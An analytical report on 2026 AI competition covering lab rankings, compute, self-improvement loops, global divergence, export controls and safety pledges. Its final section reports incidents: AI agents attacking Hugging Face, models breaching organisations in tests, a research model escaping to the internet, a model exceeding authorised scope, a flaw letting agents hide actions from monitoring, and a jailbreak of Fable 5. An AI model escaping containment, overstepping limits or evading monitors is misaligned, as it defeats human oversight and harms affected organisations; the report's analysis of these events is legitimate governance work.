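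Other tests also show a close contest. The company Artificial Analysis keeps some of its test material secret so that developers can't train on it. On 4 September, it ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Meta third among developers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Five days later, it ranked the two models equal, with Astra costing about 40% as much per task as Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

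A few companies have taken turns holding a narrow lead, OpenAI most often. Others have dropped out, including Inflection AI and MosaicML, two American start-ups whose models appear in Epoch's data for 2023. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024, and the software company Databricks bought MosaicML. Many of the two start-ups' engineers went on doing similar work for their new employers.

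### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are a good guide to how quickly others can reach the leaders' level. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

This test makes catching up easy, because an open-weight model only has to beat the older leader in 5% of resampled comparisons. If it has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, and the top score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so the gap also amounts to about half a year of progress.

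A four-month lag also matters more than it used to. Epoch AI found that the best score started rising 90% faster in April 2024, so four months now covers as much progress as seven and a half months did before. This is the effect the growth models describe.

Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. More recent scores show a similar lag. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored 153.2, just below what Gemini 3 Pro had scored six months earlier. However, most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag for open-weight models and the lag for Chinese models are largely based on the same companies.

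*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses data from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes are used to calculate ratings like those of chess players. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the top model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. A model 100 points behind would still win about 36% of its comparisons with the leader.

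They also found that developers improve most where they are furthest behind the leader. If a developer was ten points further behind in a category such as mathematics or coding, its next release gained an extra 4.8 points in that category on average.

Some of this convergence may come from the way LM Arena works. As more models enter, the tenth-best will be closer to the top even if no existing developer catches up. Voters may also find it hard to tell two good answers apart, which would hide differences that matter in difficult research. Raman and colleagues explain convergence with a theoretical model in which investment has diminishing returns. But the model leaves out the main reason to expect a runaway lead, which is that having better AI could make a developer better at research.

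The economist DeLong concluded in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, AI models are no longer a "winner-take-all" market. These percentages mean little, because the index they come from has no natural zero. The time lags are better evidence, and they show that followers have stayed several months behind the leader.

### How followers copy

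The simplest way to copy is to read what the leaders publish. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it didn't explain how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method.

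A follower can also train its model on the outputs of a rival's model, a method called distillation. The follower sends the rival's model many questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the trial and error that the first developer went through. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Leaders can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding a model's reasoning, but they still have to show customers the answers they sell.

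When a model's weights are open, followers can train it further without needing to send it questions. DeepSeek did this with smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, using R1's answers to improve them.

Staff carry knowledge that companies don't publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from several rivals for its new superintelligence laboratory. Someone who changes employer can't legally take the code, but will remember which ideas failed, which can spare the new employer some experiments. Experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Chinese companies appear to divide their computing in a similar way, so they must also be doing plenty of their own research.

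A follower can match a leader's performance with far less computing power. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 took about one eighty-sixth as much computing power to train as xAI's Grok 4, though it calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative. Kimi K2.5 still scored about a point higher when it came out six and a half months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three to ten each year. Over six and a half months, that would be a reduction by a factor of about two to three and a half. Copying, Moonshot's own inventions or waste at xAI could explain the rest of the gap.

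The followers may also be less capable than they look. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving public scores.

### Chips, money and customers

A lead in models isn't the same as a lead in computing power, and computing power is much harder to copy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much the main American developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

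| Developer | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Anthropic had about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI, but half a year later its best model was about as good as OpenAI's. More computing power helps, but a difference of this size doesn't determine who leads.

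The larger divide is between these companies and everyone else. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and very few companies could raise that much. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says their share has fallen over time. They are still only about half a year behind, which is good evidence that copying and clever engineering work. But their small share also leaves them with less computing power to run their models for customers.

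The leading developers don't dominate computing yet. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI puts the five developers together at probably under half. According to a summary of this analysis by Clawdbytes (2026), if OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled their computing power every year while the world total tripled, their joint share would reach about 80% within five years.

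That projection is very sensitive to its assumptions. It implies that the two start with about 19% of the world total. If that total grows 3.3-fold a year, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the two reach a share of only 50%. Either way, the two would have to keep quadrupling their computing power for five years, to about 1,000 times what they have now.

OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on suppliers that compete with them. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Google has so far chosen to rent chips to Anthropic, but if it decided that it needed them for its own models, Anthropic could lose capacity that would take years to replace.

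Revenue is also concentrated in two companies, though the figures are uncertain. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's was near $70 billion in late September. But most of the money for expansion comes from investors, according to Cunningham and colleagues, so a company can keep up for a while without leading in sales.

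Customers seem willing to switch. Raman and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. They calculated an "effective number" of AI developers, which is how many developers with equal shares would produce the same concentration. It rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. But people probably choose OpenRouter because they want to switch between models, so they may be much less loyal than a bank that has built its software around one supplier.

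A company can also lose access to a leading model if it is bought by one of the supplier's rivals. After SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date. Cursor can still use other models, so it is far from being eliminated. Open-weight models may also come to depend more on large companies. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, for $12.93 billion, though The Next Web reported that Nvidia had promised to keep the site open.

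### Whether the lead has started to feed itself

None of this would protect the followers if AI began to improve itself fast enough, so it matters how much AI research AI already does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

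Most of these figures measure activity. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as many discoveries, and a share can grow 100-fold and still be small. Technical workers surveyed by the research organisation METR estimated their own speed-up at 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. People are not very good at judging this. In a trial that METR published in 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though the programmers thought the tools had sped them up.

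Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate without any additional staff or chips. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. This loop sustains its own acceleration if

$$r\times u\times 6.5>1$$

Here $r$ is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, and $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. The 6.5 comes from data on how the index rises with training compute. They set $r$ at 1 because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With $r$ at 1, one more point would have to add about 15% to research effort.

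One way to estimate what a point adds is to compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any speed-up from AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added about 9% to productivity, and the strength of the loop is 0.56.

A loop of this strength would still make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help if the numbers stayed constant, but only while companies kept adding staff and chips. If the loop's strength were above 1, progress would accelerate even if companies stopped adding them.

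The result depends heavily on the inputs. Other figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Gain per point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Their own calculation | 9% | 15% |
| AI doubles productivity instead of quadrupling it | 4% | 15% |
| AI quadruples the output of staff, who make up a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

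In the last row, the loop is already strong enough. But if algorithms are improving that fast, research effort has probably also been growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. The fourfold speed-up is also very likely an overestimate, as they acknowledge. "Not yet" is therefore the best reading of the evidence, but it could well be wrong.

The gain per point is also probably rising. If productivity reached 1.5 times its starting level after eight points and four times its starting level after sixteen, the gain over the last eight would be 12% per point, much closer to the threshold than the average gain is.

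Even if the loop became strong enough, it might not stay that way. If a piece of training software runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, AI can double its speed but can't improve it further. Progress may also be fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and much slower elsewhere. Experiments still need chips, and local opposition in the US stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

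The index began growing faster in April 2024, almost a year before Anthropic's first coding agent, so the speedup doesn't show that the loop has started. Epoch notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

Even a strong loop would leave rivals behind only if it helped the leader more than it helped them. If research output rises 9% per point, a company whose models are eight points better gets about twice as much research from the same staff and chips, provided both companies use only their own models. A rival that can buy the leader's best model is at much less of a disadvantage.

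### How a compounding lead might show, or stay hidden

The followers' lag in months is better evidence of a compounding lead than the gap in points. A growing gap in points isn't enough, because it grows whenever everyone speeds up, like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars. If the lag grew from four months to six to ten, and one company stayed in front by more than the margin of error, its lead might be compounding, though the company might also just have bought more chips.

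Outsiders would need data from inside the companies to tell the difference. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithms are improving there, how the companies divide research budgets between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on how much developers spend on running models for research. If algorithms improved faster and faster at one company while its staff and computing power stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of compounding.

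The most useful experiment would be to randomly assign research teams either a new model or the previous one and compare their progress. An easier option is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If extra researchers would hardly help without more chips, automated researchers probably wouldn't help much either.

Public scores may miss a compounding lead because they cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A pause in training or a delayed release also makes a company look weaker than it is. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, but according to *Epoch AI*, a web page of notes on Epoch, this version relies mostly on internal tests and its scores aren't directly comparable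 with the public ones.

Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. Anthropic's staff reported their fourfold speed-up in April 2026, in a document about a model called Claude Mythos Preview, but no Anthropic model topped the public index until Fable 5 in June. Someone who looked only at the index in May would have put Anthropic behind OpenAI, perhaps wrongly.

Suppose a leader uses each new model internally for a month before releasing it, and followers match it four months after its release, so they are five months behind. If the leader starts keeping its models internal for a year, the followers fall 16 months behind, but the gap between released models is still four months. Losing a year of sales from its best model is a strong reason for the leader not to do this, but a company that already pays for most of its expansion with investors' money might be able to afford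 it.

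## Countries and firms that use AI: are they diverging?

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so nearly every country and firm has to get its AI from someone else. For these countries and firms, a lead of a few months among developers matters less than how soon they can start using AI. Those that start years later than others, or barely use it, could fall behind even if the leading developers stay close together.

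### Where people use AI

In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers, a group of economists at the White House, compared countries on AI investment, model performance and adoption. The US came first on most of the measures, China second and the EU third.

The gap is widest in investment. Private investors put $109 billion into AI in the US in 2024 and $9 billion in China. These figures make China look weaker than it is because they exclude its public sector, which spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. On model performance, the economists cite a Microsoft report that found only seven countries had a model among the world's best 200. Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind the US.

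Use is much more widespread. The US accounted for 19% of ChatGPT's traffic in late 2025, and Israel and Singapore used Claude the most per person. World Bank researchers found that half of the world's generative AI use in 2024 was in middle-income countries. Less than 1% was in low-income countries, although roughly one in twelve people lives there.

The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI gained 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. About 85% of the world's people live in those countries, so around 12% of people there use AI, compared with nearly 30% elsewhere. In some rich countries two in three people use AI tools, while in many poor countries about one in twenty does.

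These figures show a gap, but they don't show whether it is growing. Suppose AI use in a rich country rises from 5% to 65% in three years and a poor country follows the same path five years later. The gap reaches 60 percentage points in year three and disappears by year eight. The early gap would be large whether or not the poor country later caught up.

*AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), the press release for UNDP's report, warned that AI "could" widen gaps in economic performance, people's capabilities and government if countries failed to manage it. Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, began *The Next Great Divergence*, a set of slides on the report, with a reminder that Thomas Edison had expected films to make books obsolete. Forecasts of divergence could also be wrong.

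The White House economists don't answer the question either. They set AGI aside and list nine estimates of how much AI will add to output, from about 1% to 45% or more. All nine are for the US or the world as a whole, so none shows what would happen to a poor country.

The economists also work for an administration that wants American "dominance" in AI, and the last part of their paper promotes the administration's tax cuts, deregulation and trade deals. Their indicators mostly come from outside researchers and are more reliable than the conclusions the economists draw from them. For example, they point out that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by 2.5% a year from late 2022 to late 2025, while the G7 countries grew by 1.1%. But the partnership began only in December 2025, so it can't have caused any of that growth.

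### What a ten-year lag would do

Income, unlike the share of people who use AI, has no upper limit, so a delay can have much larger effects on it. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tries to estimate these effects. The same analysis also appeared on the ChatGDP blog.

The model treats an economy as a collection of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Machines do a fraction $f$ of the tasks and people do the rest. With capital $K$ and labour $L$, output is

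$$Y=\left(\frac{K}{f}\right)^{f}\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{1-f}$$

As AI improves, $f$ rises along an S-shaped curve and growth speeds up, because machines can multiply faster than workers. The analysis assumes the rise takes 15 years in the leading economies and that a fully automated economy grows at 18% a year, a figure from a 2024 paper by the economists Korinek and Suh. Poor countries follow the same curve ten years later. The calculation runs for 25 years and covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose incomes average $4,200.

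At the end, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Most of this result follows from two of the assumptions. If ordinary growth is 2%, full automation adds 16 percentage points a year, and the poor countries miss ten years of it:

$$e^{0.16\times 10}\approx 5$$

The table compares Mali with Britain, which stands for the leading economies and has about 25 times Mali's income per head. It assumes that both countries would grow at 2% a year without AI, and that AI's boost to growth rises in a straight line to 16 percentage points over 15 years. Incomes are scaled so that Mali's today is 1.

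| Year | Britain's income | Mali's income | Britain's as a multiple of Mali's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 1.0 | 25 |
| 10 | 52 | 1.2 | 43 |
| 15 | 112 | 1.5 | 73 |
| 25 | 678 | 5.5 | 124 |

In this model, the gap grows about fivefold in 25 years, roughly as much as it did in the two centuries after 1800, but Malians still end up more than five times as rich as they are now. Nobody becomes poorer, so the shortfall is income that poor countries would fail to gain. The estimated total is $1.2 quadrillion in present value, about 11 years of current world output. Shortening the lag by a year would recover about $42.6 trillion of it.

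The gap after the 25 years depends on the kind of growth. If the boost lasts everywhere, the gap stays the same. If it fades, the leaders slow down first and the followers catch up. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap widens faster and faster. Poor countries could also grow faster than rich ones, but Coefficient Giving thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy for free, rather than from expensive machines.

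Most economists would reject the 18% assumption. In a high-adoption scenario from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), AI adds only about 4% to output in sub-Saharan Africa over ten years. If that were the whole effect, waiting ten years to adopt AI would cause little divergence, leaving a country about 4% poorer than one that started at once.

As Andersen objected, it may be too optimistic to assume that every follower eventually completes the leaders' path. If Mali's boost levelled off at 8 points instead of 16, the gap would keep doubling about every nine years. The ten-year lag is also partly a guess. Coefficient Giving bases it on Comin and Mestieri's finding that poor countries now get new technologies soon after rich ones but use them much less. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and they are far cheaper than factory robots.

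### Why cheap access may not be enough

A student in Benin can use the same chatbot as a student in Boston, but output will grow only if firms and farms change how they produce things, which is harder in a poor country.

One is that workers there cost so little. Coefficient Giving imagines a robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000. If machine costs halve every $h$ years and a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is $R$ times as high as the leader's, automation there comes later by

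$$D=h\log_2 R$$

Wages in Seattle are 32.5 times those in Lilongwe. If robots cost the same in both cities and halve in price every three years, an employer in Lilongwe will start using them 15 years after one in Seattle. Higher interest rates or unreliable electricity in Malawi would make the wait longer, and rising wages would shorten it.

It makes sense for an employer in Lilongwe not to buy the robot, since the worker is cheaper. The danger to workers comes from robots elsewhere. Suppose a factory in Ethiopia spends $1 per shirt on labour and $1 on shipping it to Europe, while an automated factory in Europe spends $3 per shirt on machines. Once the machine cost halves to $1.50, the Ethiopian factory has to cut its prices or close. Its workers would then be worse off than before, which would be absolute displacement.

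Machines might also take over the low-wage export work that helped Japan and South Korea catch up, as Andersen feared. Countries that industrialize later would then need another way to pay for their first factories. The White House paper cites a 2022 model by Alonso and colleagues with a similar result. In that model, countries diverge when AI replaces unskilled workers, which is also when the US gains most.

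Capital may also become scarcer in poor countries. They already pay higher interest rates, and an AI boom would give investors a reason to move their money to the US or China. Coefficient Giving expects this to raise interest rates in poor countries relative to rich ones. A poor country could then get less investment than it does now and struggle even to replace its old power stations and roads.

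AI is also currently better at office work than at physical work. Banking, law and software make up a large part of the American economy, whereas Mali depends more on farming and mining. For now, this may both protect Malian jobs and slow Mali's growth. If robots never became good at physical work, poor countries could specialise in it, and Coefficient Giving's author concedes that the argument for a great divergence would then be much weaker.

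Finally, firms need electricity, internet connections and managers who can reorganise production. A Chinese car factory that already has hundreds of robots can easily add one more, while Zambia would have to build the factory first.

### What could help the followers

The price of AI is falling fast. The White House economists estimate that the price per token, the unit of text by which AI companies charge, is falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, work that costs $1,000 today would cost less than $1.50 in three years. The newest models cost more, and heavy users can run up large bills even in rich countries. But open-weight models are a few months behind the leading models, and a firm that has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer decides.

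AI could also supply some of the skills that poor countries lack. If a Nigerian company can't run a chemical plant because it has too few chemical engineers, a good AI system might help its existing staff do the work. This would ease the shortage of engineers that Ding blames for slow adoption. The plant would still need a steady power supply, but AI could improve that too, for example by helping technicians find faults in the grid.

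Some countries may skip a stage in adopting AI, as many did when they built mobile networks without ever having had many landlines. The White House economists suggest that people in developing countries might use AI mainly through smartphones, with less need for local data centres. This would probably help nurses and shopkeepers more than factories.

The leaders will also need things from abroad, including metals for data centres and robots, and the factories and workers that Davidson mentions. According to the International Energy Agency, data centres alone could need more than 10% of the current world supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, by 2030. But China produces nearly all gallium, and most factories are in countries that are already fairly industrialised. A country with copper or lithium could benefit from an AI boom, while one that mainly exports clothing might lose its customers.

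### Blocking access on purpose

Lags also grow when a government restricts others' access to AI technology. The US introduced controls on exports of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and has tightened them several times since. In 2026 it used similar powers on AI models.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the US, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody, including Americans. Fortune (2026) reported the shutdown within hours.

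The government was worried about hacking. Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small. But if the claim is right, the order didn't keep this ability away from foreigners, who could use the Chinese model.

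The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Bove (2026) confirmed in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Most customers had lost the two models for 19 days, though they could still use Anthropic's older ones. Losing access they already had was a real loss, but the delay was tiny compared with the ten years in the catch-up model.

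The precedent may matter more than the delay. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely doesn't count as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

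Davidson doubted that the US was coordinated enough to stop its companies selling AI abroad. The June order shows that the government can stop them in an evening with a single letter. Maintaining such a ban for years would be much harder, because the companies would lose most of their foreign revenue and their customers would turn to rivals. The order was also a response to a security scare, and there is no sign that the government meant to keep the economic benefits of AI at home.

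In November the US issued another rule on chips, this time covering rentals. Chinese companies had been able to rent American chips in data centres outside China without importing any. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The rule can apply even to chips already installed, if the data centre later takes on such customers.

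The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI was using about 2,300 times as much at the end of 2025, so a company held to the limit would find it very hard to train a frontier model.

China is the main target, but the rule covers every country under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists Haiti, Afghanistan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among them. Few companies there could afford to rent 750 such chips, so these countries lose little for now. They would lose more if growth came to depend on large amounts of computing power, as the catch-up model implies.

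The rule also affects countries friendly to the US. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the US. An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than a Brazilian company can. Brazil would still get the computing power, but more of the profit would go abroad.

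Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, with exceptions for approved organisations, and that Israeli chip designers can't qualify for one of the rule's exemptions. Israel and Singapore use Claude the most per person, so adopting AI early doesn't guarantee a country secure access to the hardware it runs on.

The same rule abolished one from January 2025 that would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The US had never enforced it. Most countries therefore face fewer formal restrictions than before, and the US still seems to want them as customers.

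### Leading and lagging firms

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. The White House paper cites a US Census survey in which fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in 2023 and about 10% did in September 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that a later version of the survey showed a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months. The White House paper also cites data from the payments company Ramp, in which 45% of businesses paid for AI, and a Stanford report in which 78% of organisations used it in some way in 2024.

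The surveys asked different questions of different firms. Ramp counts its own customers, many of them young technology companies, while the Census Bureau also asks restaurants and builders. Part of the gap between 10% and 45% may therefore reflect a real difference between kinds of firm. But paying for a subscription is weak evidence that a firm benefits from AI, since a firm whose staff use a chatbot to write emails may be no more productive than one without it.

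Productivity gaps between firms are also older than generative AI. OECD economists reported in 2016 that productivity had been growing several times as fast in the world's leading firms as in other firms since the early 2000s. If the gap widens further now, AI may not be the reason. Productive firms tend to have better managers and more money, which also makes them more likely to adopt AI early, so simply comparing early adopters with other firms would exaggerate AI's effect.

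There is little sign so far that firms are closing because they failed to adopt AI. About 90% of American firms weren't using it in production in September 2025, and most of them were still in business. That could change quickly if AI starts to cut costs sharply. Suppose two firms each make a product for $95 and sell it for $100. One uses AI to cut its costs by 10%, to $85.50, and lowers its price to $93. The other is as efficient as before, but now has to match the new price and lose $2 on every sale. If the first firm kept its price at $100 and took the higher profit, the second could carry on as usual.

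A firm that improves too slowly can go bankrupt, but a country doesn't go bankrupt in the same way. If everything a country makes becomes too expensive, its wages or its currency will eventually fall until foreigners want to buy something from it again. The country stays in the market, though its people may be poorer. When a firm closes, its workers can often find jobs at the firm that beat it, but immigration laws prevent most people in a poor country from moving to a richer one.

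## Agreements and rules: have they restrained competition?

In the game-theory models, rivals hold back if they lose something by breaking a promise, or if each can see soon enough what the other is doing. During 2026, AI companies and governments made, revised and sometimes dropped promises to be careful. How much any of these promises restrained competition depends on whom it bound, whether it covered the main rivals, whether outsiders could check compliance, and whether anyone behaved differently because of it.

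### A promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic first published a policy on catastrophic risks from its models in 2023. Early versions listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't meet those requirements. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment.

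Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as one reason for revising the company's earlier promise. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation hadn't arisen yet. Competition therefore weakened the promise before Anthropic had to give anything up to keep it. The company also made the revision because it had found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for models that don't exist yet.

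Under the new version, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model is handling it safely, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

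The policy requires no delay if rivals are close and one of them is careless. This may well be the usual case, because leads at the frontier have mostly lasted weeks, and one careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the second commitment. If each of five rivals independently had an 80% chance of being demonstrably safe, there would be only a 33% chance that all five were.

If two companies both adopted this policy, they might both be careful, in which case each would have to stay careful, or they might both be careless without either breaking its word. This is the stag hunt again, and the policy helps only to the extent that companies can show one another convincing evidence of safety.

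Outsiders can check parts of Anthropic's policy. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and about once a year it commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures. But its chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether a risk is acceptable, and Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead over competitors. It has to get an outside opinion on the substance of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version of the policy as an improvement in transparency and accountability, which is fair, but a company can still take a risk it has disclosed.

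The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could always rewrite it and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments. The new policy relies more on public goals. One was to launch ambitious research projects. In April Anthropic reported that it had done this, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

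### Pauses, and what they cost

Companies did stop some work in 2026, even without a firm promise to do so.

| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks; the largest run restarted on 28 August |
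| Anthropic, summer | Its models' breaches of three organisations during tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape to the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Past the planned date |

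Three of the four followed an actual incident. The exception is the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Hale reported at the end of September in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026). It is the most encouraging case, because OpenAI gave up a commercial release over test results. In the summer, OpenAI was also reacting to more than the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions early evidence that Astra, then forthcoming, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's own safety framework, so a rule written in advance may have played some part.

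The pauses were narrow. In September OpenAI said that the summer pause hadn't halted all research, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work but not stopping. Anthropic told Axios that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Within two weeks it announced the measures in the table.

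OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. One lasting burden is the software that monitors what the models do, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models themselves. Even if OpenAI monitored everything it runs this way, a company whose computing power triples every year would make up for it in two months.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI fell behind because of its two-week pause. Even if the pause had stopped all progress there, OpenAI would have lost only 0.6 points on Epoch's index at the recent rate of about 16 points a year, far less than the index's margin of error. In late September, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's new Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra earlier in the month. But new models overtake old ones every few weeks, and Anthropic had paused some of its own work in August.

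Outsiders can't easily verify a pause either. Even the date of the September escape is uncertain. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts it on 2 September, but the Press Trust of India earlier put it on the 20th. OpenAI had announced the wider pause by the 25th, so it reacted either within five days or after about three weeks.

The best evidence on outside checks comes from a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Outside reviewers can evidently find problems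 that a company has missed if it gives them access.

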